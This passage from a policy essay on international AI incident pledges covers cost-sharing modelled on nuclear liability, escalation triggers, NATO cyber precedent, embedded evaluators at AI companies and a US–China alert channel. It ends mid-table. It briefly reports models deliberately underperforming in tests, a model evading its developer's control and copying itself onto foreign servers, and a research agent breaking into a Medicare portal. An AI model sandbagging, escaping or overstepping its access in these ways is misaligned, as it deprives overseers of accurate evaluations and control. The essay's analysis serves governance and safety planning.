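Such a target would suit only part of an AI pledge. It could help pay for a pool of engineers, because the total contributed is what matters there. It would do little for monitoring or securing model weights, because one country's generous budget does not make up for another's unguarded data centre. For those tasks, members would do better to agree on a minimum standard, such as a deadline for checking every large data centre after an alert, and help poorer members meet it.

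### Where AI capacity is

Computing power is much more concentrated than military spending. In spring 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers on its list, and China about 15 per cent. The list covered only a fraction of the world's total, so these shares are rough. Model development is similarly concentrated. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones.

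Smaller developers are spread across more countries. The companies that signed the Paris Declaration include Mistral AI of France, Cohere of Canada, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy and Synthesia of Britain, according to the list on Government.nl. These countries would have some engineers of their own to contribute.

Funding for government institutes that test AI models is distributed differently. Britain's institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, while Congress had given the American institute $10 million for 2024. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years, and Australia announced A$29.9 million for its institute in late 2025. These budgets may have changed a good deal since, but Britain's lead over a much larger economy does not fit a theory in which the largest member pays the most. One likely reason is that the United States has so much expertise in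 its companies and intelligence agencies, which these budgets leave out. Another is that a government may want its own way to check the foreign models its country depends on.

The United States would probably pay for most countermeasures without a pledge, because its own citizens use the same models. Its partners could free-ride on that work, but only if it shared the results. A pledge without the United States and China would cover roughly a tenth of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate. In the three-state example, the medium-sized and small states would build a total of 30 without the large one, while the best total for the two of them would be 40. The smaller states could prepare their own hospitals and monitor their own data centres, but they would have few resources for developing countermeasures against the most advanced models.

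### Should those who create the risk pay?

In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, the danger comes from outside the alliance, so a member that spends little benefits at its partners' expense. If the danger comes from an American company's AI model, however, a country that only uses that AI model can reasonably say it owes nothing for containing the danger. Olson and Zeckhauser warned that their model could not show what anyone ought to pay.

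Developers have too little reason to test their models because their liability is weak, and making them pay for incidents would correct this. But customers also benefit from AI and can make an incident worse by neglecting their own software. A large bill would give a developer's home state another reason to deny that the company was responsible.

The nuclear industry has a treaty that divides the bill. The *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, which governments adopted in 1997, applies when an accident at a civilian nuclear plant harms people at home or in another member state. The plant's operator is liable even if it was not careless, nobody else is liable, and the operator must carry insurance or other financial security, as a summary by the IAEA explains. The state where the plant is located must make sure that at least 300 million special drawing rights are available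 for victims. (A special drawing right is an accounting unit of the International Monetary Fund, so this is roughly $400 million.)

If the damage exceeds that amount, all the members contribute public money. Each pays 300 special drawing rights per megawatt of its reactors' thermal capacity. The members add another 10 per cent of the total, divided according to their contributions to the United Nations budget. As a result, more than 90 per cent of the money comes from states with nuclear power. Half is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened. That country may let the contributing states recover their money from an operator that was at fault.

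A sensible compromise in principle is for the operator and its home state to pay first, and for other states that create the same kind of risk to pay next. Because other states would share the cost, a home state should also be a little less reluctant to admit to a serious accident.

The sums are small, however. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) puts the pooled contributions at 117.9 million special drawing rights in January 2026, or about $160 million. Even with the home state's minimum added, the total is less than 1 per cent of the compensation paid after Fukushima, which has exceeded 10 trillion yen. One reason is that a state's share of the pool for an accident elsewhere cannot exceed its share of the United Nations budget by more than eight percentage points. This limits the United States, which has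 more reactors than any other country, to about 30 per cent.

Members of the pool also pay nothing until an accident happens and the state whose courts are hearing the claims asks for the money. Victims would therefore depend on the members' promise to pay, which no accident seems to have tested.

States have been slow to join the convention. It took effect only in 2015, and Britain became the twelfth member in January 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Promoting Investable Nuclear Energy* (2025). That month, the members agreed on the *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026), which would free all states without reactors from contributing. They argued that the system could deliver its benefits only if such states joined. Every member has to ratify the change before it takes effect. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid this delay by starting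 with an exemption for countries without large developers or data centres.

A similar formula for AI could use computing power in place of reactor capacity. If every country joined, the United States would owe about 70 per cent of the bill before any cap, based on Epoch AI's 2025 estimates. The US government would be unlikely to accept that, and a cap like the nuclear one would shrink the pool. Computing power is also a poor measure of who created the risk. A data centre in Norway might run a model that an American company built and a German customer misused. A nuclear plant has one operator, but here the three parties could blame one another. If someone downloaded the model's weights and ran them anonymously, there might be nobody to charge.

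The Paris Declaration leaves these questions open. Its signatories recognise the need for laws that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", but they specify no amount, fund or court. They also affirm that everyone involved is responsible according to their role, which is nearly the opposite of the nuclear rule that only the operator is liable. Dividing responsibility by role is probably fairer for AI, but claims would take longer to settle, and victims might wait years for compensation.

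Charging the risk-creator can also conflict with getting help quickly. A home state is more likely to order a shutdown if its partners cover some of the lost income, but they would then be paying a company to stop its own faulty product. Borrowing from the nuclear convention's rule on recovering money, partners could pay promptly during the emergency and reclaim the money later if the company turned out to be at fault. A company that expected to repay the money would find the offer less attractive, but the home state could act before anyone had settled who was to blame.

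## What would set off the obligation, and who would decide?

Before partners can stop a runaway model or argue over who pays, someone has to decide that the pledge applies. Military allies usually find this easy because an invasion is obvious, and so is the government behind it. After an AI incident, partners may not know for weeks that anything has happened. The trigger, meaning the event or decision that brings the obligation into force, is therefore harder to define for AI than for war.

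### Why the trigger is hard to define

AI incidents can go unnoticed, as Services Australia found. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes two cyberattacks that unfolded at very different speeds. In the SolarWinds campaign, attackers had access for about 14 months before anyone found them, and their compromised updates reached roughly 18,000 organisations. NotPetya struck almost everywhere at once and did more than $10 billion of damage. A pledge triggered only by visible harm would have taken effect over a year late for SolarWinds and too late to stop NotPetya.

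The evidence is also split between developers and victims. A developer may know that someone has stolen a dangerous model but cannot see what the thief does next, while the victims see the damage but not the theft. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and add that developers have the least reason to report what they know.

The cause of an AI incident may be unclear even when the harm is obvious. A model attacking a hospital network could be malfunctioning or following instructions from a criminal or a government, and the traces it leaves might look much the same in each case. Gomez and colleagues report that over a third of recent AI incidents cannot be linked to a known developer. Some advanced models have also deliberately underperformed in tests, so a developer's reassuring test results may be weak evidence.

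### When honest governments disagree

Suppose that a joint shutdown would cost a state C and, if the danger is real, would save it from harm L. If the probability of real danger is p, the state expects to avoid harm of p × L. It should agree to the shutdown if

p > C/L

Two states that would suffer equal harm from an AI incident can disagree in good faith about when to shut down the model involved. Suppose the harm to each would be 400. The first state only uses the model and would lose 20 in a shutdown, so it wants to act once the probability of harm passes 5 per cent. The second is the developer's home state and would lose 80, so it wants to wait for 20 per cent. If the evidence points to 10 per cent, each expects a shutdown to avert harm of 40, which is more than the first state would lose but less than the second would. The user state may then suspect that its partner is abandoning it,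 and the home state may suspect that the user state is careless about losses that fall on others.

Sharing the cost could lead both states to act at the same threshold. If the user state paid the home state 30, each would bear 50 and both would want to act at 12.5 per cent. At 15 per cent they would shut the model down, whereas without the payment the home state would refuse. An equal split works here only because both have the same amount at stake. If the home state stood to suffer harm of only 100, it would wait for 80 per cent without a payment. The user state would then have to bear 80 of the total cost of 100 for the two to agree on a threshold, which would be 20 per cent.

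A low threshold also produces many false alarms. If every alarm had a 6 per cent chance of being real, the user state would be right to want a shutdown each time, but about 16 out of 17 shutdowns would be unnecessary. Voters in the home state would probably lose patience well before a real incident occurred.

The home state could agree to cheaper steps much earlier:

| Step | Cost to the home state | Harm averted if the danger is real | Home state acts above |
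|---|---|---|---|
| Send logs | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Suspend one function | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| Shut the model down | 80 | 400 | 20% |

This is a reason to give a pledge several triggers instead of one. But an early step can make the next one harder to justify. Once the home state has suspended the function, a full shutdown costs another 72 and prevents only another 200 of harm, so the state's threshold for a shutdown rises to 36 per cent.

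In practice, nobody could calculate p with much confidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises caution about borrowing from the nuclear and aviation industries, which can use precise probabilities. Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks lack clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. A workable trigger would have to refer to facts that officials can check quickly, such as whether a copy of the model is running on machines that its developer does not control.

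### A test for escalating AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried to write such a test. They reviewed the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's law, and rules on incidents in fields including health, finance and aviation. From 27 possible criteria they chose eight and arranged them as a flowchart:

1. Did an AI system help cause the event?
2. Is the event within the agreed scope? (Governments differ on whether to include military uses.)
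3. Is it so dangerous that governments should escalate before anyone confirms harm? This covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a system that has evaded its developer's control.
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related events?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is that harm on a five-level scale?
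6. Could it spread across borders, so that containing it needs coordination?
7. Could it do irreversible harm beyond the country affected?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a danger to other developers or countries?

The answers lead to an international response, an alert or no action. The researchers tried the test on ten real incidents and altered versions of them. Of the real incidents, five called for an international response, including a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. Two called for an alert, including an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, that contained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The researchers discarded the other three, including an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

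They also found several gaps in existing laws. Regulators often have to wait for confirmed harm. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, and the developer may be unable to see whether it has. The state also gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents. Under the EU's code, a near miss might not reach the AI Office until a final report, up to 60 days after a company has resolved a serious incident.

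Another gap is that the AI laws treat each incident separately. EU banking rules are better on this point because they require a bank to add up smaller incidents that seem to share a root cause and happen within six months. A similar rule for AI would have suited the events of 2026, when the break-ins at the Medicare portal and Hugging Face happened about a month apart and both involved OpenAI research models without their usual safeguards. Each could look minor or unusual by itself, but together they suggested a common problem.

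Some legal thresholds are also impractical in an emergency. An official could spend days deciding whether an incident was an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Gomez and Machado's shorter account of the work, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommends choosing measurable substitutes in advance and rehearsing their use on realistic cases. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) adds that incident records can help governments refine these thresholds over time.

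Even under better rules, developers would miss some incidents. Russian military intelligence funded a campaign that used AI to mass-produce fake news articles. Intelligence agencies and journalists discovered the campaign, but no developer's systems detected it. A pledge would therefore also need a way for agencies and journalists to report incidents.

Ten incidents are too few to show that the test is reliable, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge the same cases differently. The United States and Australia, for example, could reasonably have disagreed about the Medicare break-in, which happened after the researchers published. If the agent had "evaded the control" of OpenAI, the third criterion would have called for an immediate international response. If it had merely misbehaved during a task that OpenAI could have stopped, the last criterion would have called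 for an alert.

### What the health and nuclear rules add

The decision chart in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations is simpler. Officials ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If they answer yes to any two, they must notify the WHO, even if they don't yet know the cause. Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, are notifiable regardless of the answers.

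An AI version could use four questions: was the harm serious, was the system's behaviour unexpected, could the problem affect other countries, and might foreign governments restrict the product? If two yeses triggered a report, the US government would have had to report the Medicare break-in once it knew about it, because the break-in was unexpected and had already crossed a border, even though it did little damage. Two yeses would be a sensible threshold for a warning, but far too low for a shutdown.

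Under the fourth question, the prospect of restrictions obliges a government to report an outbreak, but after South Africa's experience with Omicron, that prospect is also a reason to hide one.

Nuclear regulators keep an accident's severity rating separate from the duty to report it. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from level 1 (an anomaly) to level 7 (a major accident), helps officials explain an accident to the public, while the duty to notify depends only on the danger to other countries. Keeping them separate is sensible because the first ratings can be badly wrong. Japan provisionally rated Fukushima at level 4 on the day after the tsunami, raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 only a month after the accident. If foreign help had depended on a level 7 rating, it would have come far too late.

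### NATO and cyberattacks

Like AI incidents, cyberattacks can be silent and hard to trace, and NATO has had to fit them into a promise written for invasions. At a summit in Wales in 2014, its leaders agreed that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, but they did not specify how serious it would have to be or how they would respond. According to IBTimes UK's *Nato Summit 2014*, a NATO spokesperson thought this ambiguity could deter attackers. Sorin Ducaru, a senior NATO official, defended the approach in Breaking Defense's *NATO hews to strategic ambiguity on cyber deterrence* (2014), arguing that Article 5 "was never designed to be triggered by a certain threshold" and had been invoked only once, after an attack NATO's founders never imagined.

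In 2021 NATO's leaders added that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might amount to an armed attack (Overt Defense, *NATO*, 2021). This resembles the EU's rule on adding up smaller incidents at banks, but it sets no time limit or numerical threshold. The North Atlantic Council, where all the members sit, would still decide case by case.

Albania, a NATO member, had a chance to test the policy a year later. On 15 July 2022, hackers attacked its government's servers and shut down scores of online services. Global Voices reported that when journalists in Brussels asked Prime Minister Edi Rama four days later whether Russia was responsible, he could not tell them. On 7 September, 54 days after the attack, he blamed Iran and cut diplomatic ties with it.

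Albania considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. Rama's statement described the damage as minimal compared with what the attackers had wanted (reproduced in The Iran Primer), which would have made it hard to argue that Albania had suffered an armed attack. NATO condemned the attack and promised to help Albania strengthen its defences (AFP's *NATO condemns alleged Iranian cyberattack on Albania*, 2022). The condemnation did not deter the hackers, who struck again the next day (International Cyber Law Toolkit's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*).

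Albania mainly needed investigators and engineers, and the United States had already sent some. A victim that can invoke only a promise of mutual defence must either ask for more than it needs or not ask at all. Albania could also consult its allies under Article 4, but that article promises no technical help. An AI pledge could include a separate, lower trigger for assistance.

An ambiguous trigger would be much less useful for AI malfunctions than for attacks. It may help against deliberate misuse by discouraging attackers who would otherwise stay just below a known threshold. With a malfunction there is nobody to deter, and ambiguity only gives a reluctant home state room to deny that the pledge applies.

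### Separating the emergency from the question of blame

Partners can respond to an emergency before they agree on who caused it. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that NATO could invoke Article 5 without a joint public finding about the attacker, although all the allies would have to agree to invoke it (openparliament.ca). The health regulations and the EU's rules for banks similarly require reports before anyone has identified who was responsible.

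An AI pledge could require different evidence for different actions. To suspend a model, partners need to know which model is doing the damage, and perhaps which account is running it, but not whether the user is a criminal or a spy. Sanctions and other measures against a state should wait for a proper attribution, even if it takes as long as Albania's did. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends exchanging limited evidence through a technical channel set up beforehand, before anyone makes a public accusation. Such a channel would also lower the risk that rivals mistake an accident for an attack.

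Aviation has gone further in separating safety from blame. Under international rules, accident investigators look for ways to prevent another accident and do not assign liability. This makes people more willing to report near misses. A developer might likewise share its logs sooner if partners could use them only to stop the incident and left any claims for damages to a separate investigation. But victims might then be unable to use those logs in court.

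### Who would decide?

The choice of who decides also determines how much evidence is enough. Suppose the earlier example included a third state with a shutdown cost of 40, and so a threshold of 10 per cent. If any one state can order a joint shutdown, the pledge takes effect at 5 per cent. Requiring a majority raises this to 10 per cent, and requiring unanimity raises it to 20 per cent, because the most reluctant state must also agree.

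| Who decides | Reason to declare too readily | Reason to declare too rarely |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | Others bear most of the cost of a shutdown | Embarrassment, or dependence on the home state |
| The home state | It wants an excuse to keep a powerful model from foreign users | Lost income, claims for damages and exposure of secrets |
| A council of members | Members with little to lose can outvote the home state | Members protect their own companies or defer to a powerful ally |
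| A technical body | Experts fear blame for missing a disaster | They fear losing access or angering a member |

The victim usually knows most about the damage and has the strongest reason to act quickly. It may raise the alarm too often, though Albania's restraint suggests that victims can also raise it too rarely.

The developer's home state can get the evidence faster than anyone else, but it would be judging its own company. The Soviet Union's silence about Chernobyl and Russia's denial over the ruthenium cloud suggest that a home state might not be candid about an incident. If it alone decided, it could avoid the obligation whenever helping was inconvenient.

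A council has more legitimacy, particularly for sanctions, but it can be slow, as NATO was in 2001. Governments can reduce the delay by agreeing that a response will begin unless members vote to stop it, as they did in the oil agreement. They may still find a way to block a response, as Sweden's experience in 1979 shows.

If experts decided whether an incident triggered the obligation, they could err in either direction. After the WHO declared a swine flu pandemic in 2009 and the disease proved milder than many had feared, critics in the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the organization of exaggerating the danger. Five years later, it acted too slowly on Ebola. A technical body for AI would also depend on companies and their home states for most of its evidence.

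It may therefore be better to let who decides, and on what evidence, depend on how disruptive the action would be. A victim could demand logs on its own word, since a false alarm would do the home state little harm. A full shutdown would need stronger evidence and confirmation from someone other than the victim. Even then, partners could not overrule a home state that refused to order one, but they could make its refusal known.

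### Evaluators inside the companies

Whoever decides will need a source of warning besides the AI company itself. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic did have a veto over an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but made no redactions.

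Anthropic can still redact non-public information, and has done so heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence was open to several plausible interpretations even by people who saw all of it. A foreign government with only the public version would find it even harder to judge.

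METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that two parties can agree about a danger and still disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Two governments could easily disagree in the same way about whether a trigger had been met.

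OpenAI's programme is more limited so far. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

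Under the terms Transluce published in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks of access from early December. OpenAI approves the people involved and decides on any requests for more access, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That last restriction is serious for an AI pledge, because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal research agent. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take complaints. The published terms do not mention a route to any government.

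Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which a team of six will spend four months examining training, tests and internal use, and may publicly explain the limits on its work. This at least puts evaluators where they can look for problems during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

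Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors answer to a regulator. Evaluators whose access depends on the company may hesitate to raise an alarm that the company disputes.

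An evaluator can warn others without having the power to shut a model down. A home state could require developers to let evaluators report suspected incidents to a government office within a day, confidentially and without redactions, and could promise to pass on warnings that affected a partner. Confidential reporting would address the company's worry about publishing secrets. But the partner would still depend on the home state, and a team of six could miss a great deal among billions of runs.

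### What technical verification could add

Governments might also check some facts without relying on a developer's account. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to verify how a country uses large numbers of AI chips. Security features in the chips could record what the chips run, devices on the network could intercept data passing between them, and sensors could check their power use against the work their owner has declared. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

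The methods that rely on people could start soonest, though how well they work depends on whether staff are willing to talk. The technical methods still need substantial research, and a determined state could probably get around them today. They also apply to thousands of chips running for months, so they would miss an agent that needs only a few rented machines for an hour.

Such tools would be more useful after the alarm had been raised. If a home state claimed to have stopped a large model, power readings could help partners check whether the data centre had really stopped running heavy computation. The readings could not rule out a copy running elsewhere, so partners would also have to check their own data centres.

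## Could rivals make such a promise, or only allies?

Most developers of frontier models are in the United States or China, so a pledge that only allies could join would leave out one of the two countries. If a model escaped from an American company and copied itself onto Chinese servers, the US government could not order those servers shut down. The two governments are very unlikely to promise to defend each other, but they agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept several modest promises to each other during the Cold War.

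### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026, in New York, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese trade negotiators that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He presented this as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although China has long wanted to reopen discussion of them. China did not initially say whether it accepted the proposal.

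Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended five days later, and both governments then announced the channel in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House text promises more talks "by" November and refers to "SI", short for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text uses "AI" and promises the talks "in" November. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the channel one sentence.

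The two sides have since described the arrangement differently. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods of testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The September texts do not mention alerts or limit the channel to serious incidents. Chinese state media's report on the same speech, Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), mentions the new dialogue but not the channel.

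China's commerce ministry treats the AI talks with the United States as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and technology officials led an earlier round in Geneva in 2024. An analysis from Fudan University attributes the change to the trade teams' frequent meetings and fairly stable relationship. But a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks too, and trade negotiators would not be the ones tracing an escaped model.

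Much about the channel is still unspecified. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that it had found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On the four-level scale, the governments have agreed to build a way to notify each other but have not published a promise to use it.

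Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is the American account, but if China shares it, the agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The report of Bessent's interview does not mention the incident channel, and by early December neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

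The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in foreign data centres. Bessent said an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Still, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September agreements as an effort to make relations less dependent on the two leaders' personal diplomacy (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)).

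### What Cold War rivals promised each other

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed one another. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with two Soviet ships in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Neither government wanted a captain's misjudgement to start a war.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their navies behaved near each other. Ships watching the other side had to keep a safe distance and could not point guns or missile launchers at its vessels. The navies had to signal their manoeuvres and give several days' public notice of dangerous exercises. Complaints went through naval attachés, and officers from both sides met about once a year to review them. The agreement did not limit the size of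 either fleet or settle the two countries' other disputes.

The agreement seems to have worked fairly well. In 1983 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. But it applied only on the high seas. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The governments disagreed about which rules applied there.

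An agreement from the year before is closer to an AI pledge, because it committed two enemies to admit losing control of their most dangerous technology. In 1971 the two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. When a missile exploded in its tube on a Soviet submarine near Bermuda in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev told President Reagan within about a day and said that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. His government had been much slower to admit the Chernobyl accident that spring. He may also have had other reasons to tell Reagan quickly, since the two were due to meet the following week and American aircraft would soon have spotted a burning submarine off their own coast.

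The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to create in 1987, handle more routine business. Staff in Washington and Moscow exchange standard messages around the clock, mainly about missile tests and the movement of weapons that treaties cover. Under New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries sent each other more than 25,000 notifications. Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023 but said it would continue to give notice of missile launches under a separate agreement.

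In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Russia not to interfere in the American election. Russia received the warning but denied doing anything wrong, and the centres gave the United States no way to make it cooperate.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Record |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | A direct line between leaders, with no duty to use it | Leaders used it in the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 |
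| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Immediate notice of an incident that might risk war | Few known occasions to use it |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Rules for ships and aircraft, and regular reviews | Fewer dangerous encounters |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Routine messages at any hour | Tens of thousands of messages, with fewer since 2023 |
| US–China defence telephone line, 2008 | Calls between defence officials | China declined a call after the balloon incident of 2023 |

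Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers the centres a useful model for AI but notes that governments own their nuclear weapons, and so already know what they have to report, while private companies build frontier AI models. American rules mostly encourage these companies to share information voluntarily, so the US government could have a fully staffed AI channel but no information to send through it. A fixed form for messages would at least make officials decide in advance what they need to learn from companies, which Al-Sayed counts among the model's merits.

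### Calls that China did not answer

The American and Chinese armed forces have shared a telephone line since 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

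Communication between America and China has broken down at tense moments. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in April 2001, American diplomats in Beijing struggled for hours to find a Chinese official who would talk to them. In August 2022 China cancelled several kinds of military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. Senior commanders did not resume contact until December 2023, after a summit between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping.

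Chinese officers often need approval from political leaders before they can say anything useful, which makes a quick answer difficult. China has also used silence as a form of protest. Some Chinese officials have compared crisis lines to seat belts that encourage people to speed. They suspect that the United States would send more ships and aircraft close to China if it knew it could settle a collision by talking. This is the same moral hazard argument, applied to a rival instead of an ally.

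The seat-belt objection is weaker for AI. American companies would have little reason to test their models less carefully just because two governments could telephone each other. But the other two reasons apply to AI too. A Chinese official who received news of a runaway American model might wait for instructions, and might be told not to reply if the governments were quarrelling over Taiwan at the time.

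A warning can also reach the wrong people. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and President Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.

### Why a rival might keep a modest promise

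An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it as long as the other does. Rivals need such agreements more than allies do, because they have less friendship to lose by breaking their word. In the inequality B + R ≥ C, the value of the relationship (R) is small for rivals, so the direct benefit of keeping the promise (B) must nearly match the burden of keeping it (C).

For some AI incidents, a state would benefit from warning its rival. If an American model escaped to Chinese servers, a prompt warning would help China find and remove the copies before they caused damage in either country. If the benefit to the United States were 10 and the harm from exposing its mistake were 4, it would send the warning even if it had promised nothing. Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also saw room for cooperation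 where both countries are vulnerable, as in cybersecurity.

The promise would be harder to keep if an incident threatened only China. The United States would still lose 4 by sending a warning but would gain nothing right away, and a hostile government might even welcome the damage. Its main reason to warn China would be to get warnings in return. Suppose that future Chinese warnings are worth 10 to the United States, and that China would stop sending them if it discovered that the United States had kept quiet. If the chance of discovery is 60 per cent, the United States loses 6 on average by staying silent, which is more than 4, so it sends the warning. If the chance is 30 per cent, the average loss is only 3, so it says nothing. The promise is self-enforcing only when the chance of discovery is above 40 per cent.

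The Incidents at Sea agreement may have lasted because each navy could see whether the other was keeping its word and could respond in kind. A captain knew immediately if the other ship was pointing its guns at him. Most AI incidents are much harder to see. A promise to warn a rival would therefore work better for a system already spreading across the rival's networks than for a brief intrusion the rival might never discover.

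Rivals can sometimes help each other as well as warn each other. When the Russian submarine Kursk sank in August 2000, Russia waited four days before accepting British and Norwegian help. All 118 men on board died, most of them at once, and the rest probably could not have been saved. Five years later, a small Russian submarine became tangled in cables and nets off the Pacific coast. This time Russia quickly asked several countries for help, and a British underwater robot freed the vessel with all seven men alive. The Russian navy had to let foreigners see some of its equipment, but it did not have to give up anything it was competing over. Help with an escaped AI model would be more sensitive, because the details a rival would need to recognise the model might also help that rival build one.

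### Reasons to keep quiet, and reasons to doubt a warning

A government that admits to losing control of a model also admits that its safeguards failed. It may reveal how capable its most secret systems are, which of its networks are damaged and how long its engineers will be busy. An ally might use this information to help, but a rival could use it to attack while the defenders were distracted, or to argue that other countries should stop buying American or Chinese AI.

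The warning might also be a trick. A government could report a nonexistent flaw to make its rival suspend a profitable model, or to watch how the rival's cyber defences respond. The rival can limit this risk by investigating a warning before deciding whether to shut anything down. A false alarm would then waste a few days of its engineers' time and make the next warning from the same source less convincing.

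The suspicion that a warning is cover for an attack is harder to deal with. If an American AI system damaged a Chinese power grid, the US government might say that the system had escaped, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. Suppose Chinese officials initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 10 per cent. How they should react to an American message depends on who would send one, and when.

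| Message from the United States | Chance it sends this after an accident | Chance it sends this with a deliberate attack | Chance of a deliberate attack, given the message |
|---|---|---|---|
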